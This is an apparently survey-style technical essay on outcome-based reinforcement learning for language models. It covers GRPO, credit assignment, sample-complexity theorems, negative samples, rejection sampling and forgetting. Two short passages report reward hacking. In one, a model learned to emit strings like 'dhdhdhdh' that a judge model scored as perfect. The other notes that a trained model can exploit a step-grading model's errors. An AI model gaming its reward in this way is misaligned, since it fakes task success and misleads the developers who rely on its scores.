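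Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates how little information a final-answer score provides. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 5%, it carries about 0.29 bits. Over an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, whereas each token of ordinary text supplies perhaps 3 bits late in pretraining. The essay notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than many bits about someone's choice of words. The comparison is therefore better at explaining why RL needs so much compute than at predicting how good the result will be.

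Some methods use the same final-answer check to assign credit to individual parts of an attempt. *VinePPO* (2024) samples extra attempts from intermediate points and uses their success rate as an unbiased estimate of $V(s)$. This is possible because a program can return a language model to any point in its own text. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict this value, and *VinePPO* found its predictions biased. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, has the model identify the step where a failed attempt went wrong and samples several new continuations from there. This consistently did better than restarting from random steps and better than GRPO, a widely used algorithm that gives all tokens of an attempt the same credit. Neither method uses step labels, but both need extra sampling or a good guess about where to restart.

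Another option is to have a second language model mark the wrong steps, as *CAPO* (2025) does, so that the update can penalize those steps and not the correct ones. This is more complicated than checking only the answer, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

### How many more attempts the missing step labels cost

More data can average out noise, so the useful comparison is how much data outcome scores and step scores each need. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the difference is modest under certain conditions.

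Their setting is a fixed set of $n$ attempts of $T$ steps each. Every step has a hidden reward, and the data show only the total for each attempt. The method fits a function that assigns a reward to each individual step, choosing it so that its totals match the recorded ones as closely as possible. With these fitted rewards filled in, any algorithm designed for step-level data can run. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the fitted function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor,

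$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The length $T$ enters as a power, not as an exponent.

Jia and colleagues' proof addresses the possibility that the fitted function rates one step too high and another too low, so that the errors cancel and every total is still right. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same state. If the errors before that state varied between attempts, no fixed set of errors after it could cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong.

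$C(\pi)$ is the coverage condition. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the policy $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that action in that state:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{t}\,\sup_{s,a}\,\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_t^{\mathrm{data}}(s,a)}$$

A good policy can combine steps in a way that no attempt in the data did, as long as each step occurs often enough somewhere in the data. For example, if an attempt has 20 steps, each with a single state and two choices, and the choices in the data were made by coin flips, then a policy that always makes the right choice has $C = 2$. If the data had to cover whole attempts, the ratio would be $2^{20}$, about a million.

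Language models fit this condition badly. The state is all the text so far, so two attempts never share a state after they diverge, and the last state contains the entire attempt. Covering the steps then amounts to covering whole attempts, as Jia and colleagues concede when they discuss a training method for language models. Their comparison between outcome scores and step scores remains true, but the two bounds it compares may both be too large to be useful. In practice, a network treats many different texts similarly, such as two that differ only in using "so" or "therefore". This probably helps, but the theorem does not cover it.

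The total reward must also be the sum of the hidden step rewards, and in a chain of reasoning it usually isn't. Ren and Xie (2026) analyzed both cases in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* When the rewards add up, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ from totals alone takes on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, a factor of $T$ more than the $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ needed with step rewards. When an attempt earns 1 only if every step succeeds, the number of attempts needed can grow like $2^T$, even with good coverage of the individual steps.

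A combination lock illustrates how many more examples learning can require when only the final result is scored, rather than each step. Suppose the lock has 20 dials with two positions each, and the data are random settings. If each dial is labeled right or wrong, one setting is enough, because a wrong dial must belong in its other position. If the only label is "open" or "shut", nearly every setting is labeled "shut", which rules out only that setting. Ren and Xie's bound implies that more than 260,000 settings are needed before the expected shortfall can drop below one eighth.

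In outcome-based RL, by contrast, the model collects new attempts as it improves. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for this setting that is also polynomial in length and dependent on a form of coverage. They also constructed two-step problems on which learning from outcome scores takes more attempts than learning from step scores, by a factor exponential in the number of dimensions of the reward function.

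Outcome scores need not be much worse than step scores, but they can be. When one mistake spoils the answer, a lot depends on the starting model. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, about 36% of its attempts succeed, so RL has many successes to learn from. At 50% per step, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. Using shorter problems is one way to avoid this, and there is a theorem about them.

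### A task where final answers provably teach the steps

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a task in which $2m$ numbered points are randomly arranged into two separate chains of $m$ points each. The prompt lists all the links in arbitrary order and then names a starting point, and the model must name the last point of the chain that contains it. It may write any number of other points first. The attempt stops when the model writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the model wrote before it.

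A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it outputs a token. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of layers, there is some chain length at which a model that answers in one step falls short of full reward by a constant amount. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory ($\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$).

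If the model can write intermediate points, a single layer is enough. The model looks up the link that leads out of the current point, writes the point at the other end, and repeats. But a model that wanders back and forth along the correct chain, mostly backwards, also reaches the right end eventually and earns almost the same reward, so the reward doesn't single out the direct procedure.

The main theorem is that RL still finds the direct procedure. If a fixed share $c$ of the training problems start within a few links of the end, then after training time of order $m^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, the model moves one link forward at every step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds for every starting point, even those further from the end than any in training.

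The reason lies in what happens when the model jumps to a distant point. By symmetry it is then equally likely to finish at either end, so its expected reward is one half. If $h$ is the probability of at least one jump and $S_0$ the success rate without jumps, the overall success rate is

$$S = (1-h)\,S_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

If an untrained model jumps on 30% of its steps and otherwise moves forward, then from three links away it avoids jumping in 34% of attempts and succeeds in about 67%. Fewer jumps would noticeably raise its success rate, so the gradient makes jumps less likely. From 50 links away, it avoids jumping about twice in a hundred million attempts. Its success rate is one half to seven decimal places, and a small change in its behaviour makes no visible difference. Moving forward is the same operation at any distance from the end, so what the model learns on short problems carries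 over to long ones.

The same reasoning shows that if every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays practically unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with $m$. This differs from the failure where every attempt fails, because about half the attempts still earn a reward throughout, but the rewards have almost nothing to do with the steps. SFT does not face this particular obstacle, since a worked solution to a long problem would show all of its steps.

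The theorem covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, trained with exact gradients from a starting model that already moves forward more often than backward. Most of these restrictions seem to matter little. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained one-layer models from small random weights with ordinary sampling. On 12-point chains, a model trained on problems of at most four steps solved every test problem of up to 11 steps by going link by link.

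They then ran the comparison on two language models with 3 billion parameters. Each problem lists equations in shuffled order that define 15 binary variables, and the model has to find the value of one of them. Difficulty is the number of links in the longest chain of dependencies leading to that variable. The reward depended only on the final answer and the output format. The table gives accuracy on problems with 14 links.

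| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 links only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Even mix of 1 to 14 links | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Even mix of 1 to 9 links | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Since every answer is 0 or 1, the models in the top row did about as well as guessing, even after 800 updates on 14-link problems like those in the test. The models in the bottom row solved nearly all the test problems without ever training on a 14-link problem. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on three levels spread from easy to hard, but 52.9% after training on three levels all close to the hardest, so variety of difficulty does not explain the result. Training on very easy problems alone was not enough either.

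Few problems have answers that a model can guess half the time, and such answers make hard problems less informative. In another experiment, a 100-million-parameter model first trained on worked solutions to easier arithmetic problems. After RL on 20-operation problems alone, it solved 43% of such problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85% after RL on a mix of problems with 10 to 20 operations. Including the easier problems in RL still helped a lot, but leaving them out did not reduce the model to guessing.

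### What the verifier has to do

All of this assumes that the verifier gives better results higher scores. The binary equations show one way this can fall short, since a model can learn little from even a perfectly accurate check if guesses pass it too often. This is rarely a problem for arithmetic with a numerical answer. In an example from RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the model must sum all primes below 20, and a guess will hardly ever be the correct answer, 77.

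The check also has to stay accurate while the model trains against it. A program that compares two numbers gives the model little to exploit, but a language model acting as judge has billions of parameters and many odd weaknesses. Karpathy described a run with such a judge in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh", which the judge gave full marks. Developers can add such strings to the judge's training data as examples of bad answers, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. He thought that training against a judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for hundreds. Using a judge to score the individual steps of a solution has the same problem.

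Many tasks have no simple, reliable check. The lecture's other example, an explanation of opportunity cost, can be clear or muddled, complete or incomplete, and there is no stored answer to compare it with. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that models have made dramatic progress in programming partly because unit tests either pass or fail, while writing is much harder to judge. For tasks that are hard to judge, developers train a reward model on human preferences, but Srivastava and Aggarwal note that this introduces errors of its own. Other tasks have a clear result that takes too long to arrive. If a project runs for a month and then succeeds or fails, the result is easy to verify, but a model would learn very little from one bit of feedback a month.

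## Learning from the relative value of attempts

The third premise of the argument is that a model can learn which attempts are better by comparing them, which it can't do with a single reference solution. Most RL algorithms compare attempts by their advantage, which is an attempt's reward minus the average reward on that problem. The multipliers of +0.5 and −0.5 in the pens problem are examples.

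### Why subtracting the average helps

Subtracting the average looks as if it should change what the model learns, because wrong attempts now push the model away, whereas a reward of 0 had no effect. On average it makes no difference. Let $b$, the baseline, be any number that does not depend on the attempt in question. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

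The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

The baseline does change the noise, including the random pushes on tokens that have no bearing on the answer. The variance of those pushes is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2]$, which is smallest when $b$ equals the average reward. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, the value is 0.9 without a baseline and 0.09 with one, so training needs a tenth as many attempts for the same precision. (For a token that decides the outcome, the average is not always the best baseline, but a long solution has few such tokens.)

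*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) compares REINFORCE with advantages and REINFORCE with raw rewards on three small models. On five sets of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% before training, 38.3% after training with advantages and 30.9% after training with raw rewards. The other two models also did better with advantages, by about one and four points. Computing these advantages also involved dividing by the standard deviation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

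### GRPO with eight attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, with 16 attempts per question. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the attempt gets this multiplier. With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct attempt therefore gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

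| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare results get the largest multipliers. When all eight attempts get the same score, there is nothing to compare, so the update is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates, from the measured success rates of about 216,000 mathematics problems, that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight.

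Bay and Yearick show that including the attempt's own reward in the group mean is harmless, even though $b$ must not depend on the attempt. The reward $r_i$ minus the group mean is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean reward of the other attempts. With eight attempts, using the group mean therefore makes the update one-eighth smaller and otherwise leaves it the same.

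GRPO also has a KL penalty and a clipping rule. DeepSeek made 16 updates from each large batch of attempts, so the later updates used text from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO weights the attempts by how much their probability has changed since sampling, and clipping removes the incentive to push that change beyond a set range. Carrino and colleagues dropped both the weights and the clipping without losing average accuracy on the same five sets of problems.

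### One update under SFT and under RL

Suppose a problem has three possible methods, A, B and C, and only A and B lead to the correct answer. The model picks A with probability 0.1, B with 0.6 and C with 0.3, and the reference solution uses A. The table shows how one training step changes the softmax score of each method.

| Update | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
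| SFT on the reference solution | +0.90 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| RL, averaged over attempts | +0.03 | +0.18 | −0.21 |

The first row follows from the slope of the SFT loss. The second is each method's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of 0.7. For B, that is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18.

As with the per-minute route in the babysitting problem, SFT lowers the score of B, the model's usual correct method. With a step size of 0.1, the chance of a correct answer falls from 70% to 69.85%, because B loses more probability than A gains. Further training on A would eventually reverse this. The RL step raises the chance of a correct answer to 70.8%. It raises the scores of both correct methods, but B's score rises six times as much as A's because B was already six times as likely. RL therefore tends to concentrate on answers the model was already likely to give.

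RL and SFT are closer than the table suggests, however, because an attempt with a reward of 1 and no baseline gets the same update as a reference solution. With rewards of 1 and −1, the RL loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{RL}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big]}_{\text{correct attempts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]}_{\text{wrong attempts}}$$

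Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SRFT* that the first part has the form of SFT, except that the model wrote the solutions itself. The second part does the opposite of SFT, training the model to make its attempts less likely. Each part weights its attempts by how often they occur.

On average, the two parts push in the same direction. Training only on correct attempts, with a reward of 1, gives an average step of

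$$0.1\times(0.9,-0.6,-0.3) + 0.6\times(-0.1,0.4,-0.3) = (0.03,\,0.18,\,-0.21)$$

and training only on wrong attempts, with a reward of −1, gives

$$0.3\times(0.1,0.6,-0.7) = (0.03,\,0.18,\,-0.21)$$

These match because the total probabilities of correct and wrong attempts add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. This weakens the third premise, since comparing correct attempts with wrong ones gives no better direction on average than imitating fresh correct attempts. But the individual updates are very different. An update on A takes 0.6 away from B, while an update on C raises both correct methods.

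### Rejection sampling and preference pairs

Like STaR, rejection sampling (also known as RAFT or rejection fine-tuning) applies SFT only to correct attempts, but it samples several attempts at each problem. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) likewise treats it as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, but the equivalence is exact only if the model takes one gradient step before sampling again. If the model trains for a long time on one batch, it is learning from fixed trajectories, although it wrote them itself.

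Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. Given a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$ to the same problem, it minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two terms. DPO does use comparisons, but its original form takes them from a fixed dataset. The loss also depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the correct response becomes less likely, as long as the wrong one becomes less likely still.

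### Which problems count most

The division by the standard deviation is the most disputed part of GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it creates a difficulty bias, giving too much weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Verma describes the formula as loudest for problems that are almost decided. This is true of single attempts, such as the lone failure with −2.65, but not of the whole update. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update for one problem is

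$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the group's standard deviation, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that make its correct and its wrong attempts more likely. A group split four to four has $\sigma = 0.5$, compared with 0.33 for one split seven to one, so the even split still counts for more. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, which gives 0.25 and 0.11. The division therefore raises the weight of the seven-to-one group from 44% to 66% of the even one's.

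*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives what each method maximises as a function of $p$, the chance of a correct answer to a given problem. The last three columns show how much a small rise in $p$ increases each objective from different starting points, when groups are large.

| Method | Objective for each problem | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
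| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | about $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Rejection sampling, equal number of correct attempts per problem | about $\log p$ | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Extra weight on hard problems may be useful, but the reason for giving the same boost to a problem that the model solves 95% of the time is less clear. Dropping the division gives Dr. GRPO, which maximises plain accuracy. *DisCO* (2025) objects that this still leaves a weighting of $p(1-p)$. The gradient of plain accuracy contains the same factor, because a success rate $p$ near 0 or 1 barely responds to a change in the scores. The weighting is therefore a bias only if the goal is something other than average accuracy.

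The division does more harm when outcomes involve chance. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that dividing this way makes models overconfident when they predict the probability of uncertain events. GRPO's original loss also has a length bias because it divides each attempt's loss by the number of tokens. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

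### Evidence on wrong attempts

An early experiment suggested that wrong attempts were very useful for training. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then sampled up to 100 attempts per problem from the fine-tuned models, kept at most four correct ones, and trained on those. This worked as well as doubling the number of problems with solutions from the stronger models. Part of the gain came from having several solutions per problem, but training on one self-written solution per problem also beat training on one from the stronger models by more than a point.

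Training a model on more of its own solutions stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually hurt performance. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to unnecessary or wrong steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer. When the researchers deliberately added such steps, the trained model did worse than the model that had written the solutions.

Wrong attempts helped only when the team used them selectively. DPO on whole correct and wrong solutions did no better than SFT. Their alternative looked for the step where a wrong attempt became hard to rescue:

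1. Sample eight wrong attempts at a problem.
2. After each step of an attempt, sample continuations and estimate the chance that the best of five would be correct.
3. Find the first step where this chance is lowest, and cut the attempt off there.
4. Run DPO with the correct solution as the better response and the shortened attempt as the worse one.

This matched the effect of eight times as much SFT data. Like VinePPO, it needed only checks on final answers. Setlur and colleagues also prove that an idealised version, in which both responses share their opening steps, has the same optimum as RL that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage.

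The eightfold figure corresponds to a modest drop in errors, because extra SFT data helped little. The error rate fell roughly as the amount of data to the power −0.15 on GSM8K and −0.05 on MATH, so eight times the data would cut errors by about 27% and 10%, respectively. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for the extra sampling.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on wrong attempts alone. They used 7,500 MATH problems with eight attempts each. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set, where pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts.

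| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 90.6% | 95.5% |
| Both, with correct attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 92.4% | 96.7% |

A model trained only on incorrect attempts came within a point of GRPO on the first try and lost no accuracy at 256 tries. Zhu and colleagues explain that lowering a wrong token's score moves probability to the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were. If most of the alternatives are good, as in a model with strong mathematical pretraining, this shift is enough to improve the model. The update is also small for tokens with a probability near 1, so the model keeps the ordinary grammar it used in wrong solutions.

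The halves of the loss for correct and wrong attempts have the same average gradient, so the gap between them must come from something else, such as sampling noise, clipping or reusing each batch for several updates. Sampling noise probably matters most. Training on a correct attempt makes other correct attempts less likely, and the updated model then generates the next attempts. A method that happens to be sampled more often early on can therefore keep gaining probability until it replaces the others, an effect that training on wrong attempts does not have.

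Later tests were less favourable to using wrong attempts alone. Zhu and colleagues had themselves seen performance decline after hundreds of updates, and had tested only Qwen models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models:

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind of attempt alone improved the training reward, but both together did better. Wrong attempts alone only equalled the combination at pass@32.
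- On a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, either kind alone did damage.
- On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on correct attempts led the model to guess answers without reasoning, while training on wrong ones eventually produced garbled characters.

Lowering the probability of wrong tokens does not specify which other tokens should become more likely, so the garbled text makes sense if the alternatives are not mostly good. The best setting Tang and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct attempts half the weight of wrong ones.

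Leaving out wrong attempts also lowers scores, by an amount that seems to depend on the model. When Carrino and colleagues set all negative advantages in GRPO to zero, their 0.5-billion-parameter model dropped from 25.6% to 17.0%, below its starting point of 19.8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.3.

Most studies agree that training on wrong attempts keeps a model's output varied. *EAPO* (2026) found this in open-ended question answering, where training on correct attempts alone reduced variety and training on wrong ones increased it. The kind of mistake also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which models learned much more from near misses than from random errors, and it trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions.

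Learning only from failures probably makes the most sense when a verifier can reject answers but not confirm them. In programming, a failed test proves there is a bug, but a program can pass a few public tests and still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On two sets of programming problems, 21% and 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. Their method lowers the probability of rejected attempts and never directly raises that of accepted ones. The strength of each update depends on the share of attempts in the group that passed, so the model does not change if every attempt fails. Averaged over five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, pass@16 was 46.9% before training, 48.9% with GRPO and 52.9% with their method.

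### How close filtered imitation comes

If wrong attempts were essential, rejection sampling should do much worse than GRPO. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this using problems from a set of about 860,000, with four attempts per problem. "RAFT++" is rejection sampling with GRPO's clipping and its correction for outdated attempts. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

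| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection sampling (RAFT) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without unanimous groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat plain REINFORCE, which, unlike RAFT++, uses wrong attempts. RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds. Then its output became less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. DPO with fresh pairs in each round reached only 48.8% on the Qwen model.

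Xiong and colleagues then changed REINFORCE one step at a time to find out why GRPO did better. Most of the improvement came from discarding problems on which all four attempts were wrong. With a reward of −1 and no baseline, training on such a problem makes all four attempts less likely without showing the model a better one. GRPO avoids this automatically because its advantages are zero on these problems. Dividing by the standard deviation added little, so the difficulty bias may matter less in practice than the number of papers about it suggests.

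Filtered imitation may not match GRPO for very weak models. In Carrino and colleagues' experiments, rejection sampling nearly equalled GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model (36.0% against 37.3%), but cut the smallest model's accuracy from 19.8% to 8.7%. Their version kept the highest-scoring attempt for each problem, apparently even when every attempt was wrong, which would hurt a weak model most.

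Rejection sampling also differs greatly from SFT on fixed solutions. Xiong and colleagues had the model write new attempts in every round and used the verifier that supplies the reward in RL to select which ones to keep. Their result suggests that penalising wrong attempts adds little to accuracy once a model trains on its own correct ones, but it does not show that solutions written in advance by someone else would work as well.

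## Does the benefit come from the reward or from the model's own data?

Rejection sampling performs almost as well as GRPO without penalising wrong attempts, so much of RL's advantage over SFT may come from training on the model's own solutions. Moving from SFT to outcome-based RL changes both who writes the solutions and how training scores them, whereas other methods change only one.

| Who writes the solutions | Training imitates good solutions | Training compares good and bad ones |
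| --- | --- | --- |
| A person or another model, beforehand | SFT | DPO on fixed pairs |
| The model in training | Rejection sampling, on-policy distillation | GRPO |

Rejection sampling is a borderline case because it trains the model by imitation but needs a verifier to choose which attempts to imitate. On-policy distillation uses a teacher model to score every token of the student's own attempts, so it doesn't need a verifier.

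### Why a model's own samples look useless

A model's own samples give it no new facts about the task, so it is not obvious why training on them should help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalized this puzzle as a theorem in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They mostly study training on human preferences, where the data are pairs of responses labeled to show which is better. An offline method such as DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs. An online method first fits a reward model to the pairs, then has the policy write new responses and trains it on the reward model's scores. Because those scores are derived from the original pairs, they can contain no more information than the pairs do, and may contain less.

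The theorem assumes that reward models and policies are equally flexible, in the sense that every reward model is the log-probability of a response under some policy $\hat\pi$. Suppose the RL step maximises reward plus entropy, $H(\pi)$, which measures how varied the policy's output is. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y)] + H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y)-\log\pi(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

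and the maximum is at $\pi=\hat\pi$. RL returns the policy that was already implicit in the reward model, and fitting that reward model was the same calculation as fitting the policy directly. The proof requires exact optimisation and leaves out the reference model, although a similar theorem with one more assumption covers DPO, which has one.

In practice the online method does better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using DPO for both methods so that only the data differed. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per text, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed about the same as they varied the amount of preference data. They also tested other explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the data barely helped, which suggests that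 the gap didn't arise merely because extra samples made optimisation easier.

Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that for many problems, recognising a good solution is simpler than producing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must choose the right direction at every junction. A limited dataset may be enough to learn the simple judge but not the policy. RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas offline training searches among all policies.

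If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the score counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with a human-written one. Judging by that score requires the human-written summary, and a policy that had it could copy it out. Online training did not help here either. Both results fit the explanation, but both changes also altered the task in other ways, and none of these experiments involved reasoning.

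### What changes with a verifier

In reasoning tasks with an automatic verifier, the gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it is about as wide as it can be. The verifier only compares two numbers, which is trivial and doesn't have to be learned from data.

The argument that sampling adds no information is also weaker when a verifier checks each new attempt than when a reward model predicts labels from old data, as in Swamy and colleagues' work. Running tests on a new program can reveal a fact that was in no dataset of solutions. The case is less clear for mathematics problems with stored answers. The SFT solution to the babysitting problem also ends in 10, so a learner that made perfect use of its data would gain nothing from the check. But SFT treats the 10 as one more token to copy, while RL uses it to mark any number of new attempts right or wrong. The theorem concerns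 the information in the data, but the practical difference between the methods may come mostly from how much of that information each one uses.

The source of the attempts also matters more with a verifier, because a verifier can only correct mistakes that appear in them. Checking another model's attempts may reveal little about the mistakes made by the model being trained.

### Forgetting depends mostly on the source of the data

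The clearest evidence on the two factors concerns forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as GRPO improved accuracy on the new task, but with SFT even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop in those scores.

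They then tested a method for each of the four cells in the table above, using the chemistry questions. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 represented imitation of the model's own correct attempts, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, represented comparisons on fixed data. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The source of the data had a large effect on forgetting, and whether the method used wrong answers had little.

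Their explanation is that on-policy training finds solutions close to the base model. Let $p$ be the base model's distribution over responses to a problem, $S$ the set of correct responses, and $q$ any policy that gives only correct ones. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the closest perfect policy is $p(\cdot\mid S)$, which drops the wrong responses and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong attempts produces exactly this distribution.

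In the earlier problem, the model picks method A with probability 0.1, B with 0.6 and C with 0.3, and only C is wrong. All three policies in this table are always right.

| Policy after training | KL divergence from the base model |
| --- | --- |
| A and B in their original proportion of 1 to 6 | 0.36 |
| Always B | 0.51 |
| Always A, as in the reference solution | 2.30 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised form of RL ends at the policy closest to the base model among those that maximise reward. The proof assumes a mathematical property that neural networks do not generally have. Ordinary gradient steps also shift some probability from A to B, because they raise B's score faster, but even a model that always uses B stays much closer to the base model than one that copies the reference.

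They also found that the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. To test this over many runs, they used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The new task was to label each digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for a 4. As in reasoning, many different policies can get every answer right. Over about 500 training runs and checkpoints per method, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. No measure of the change in the network's weights accounted for more than 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

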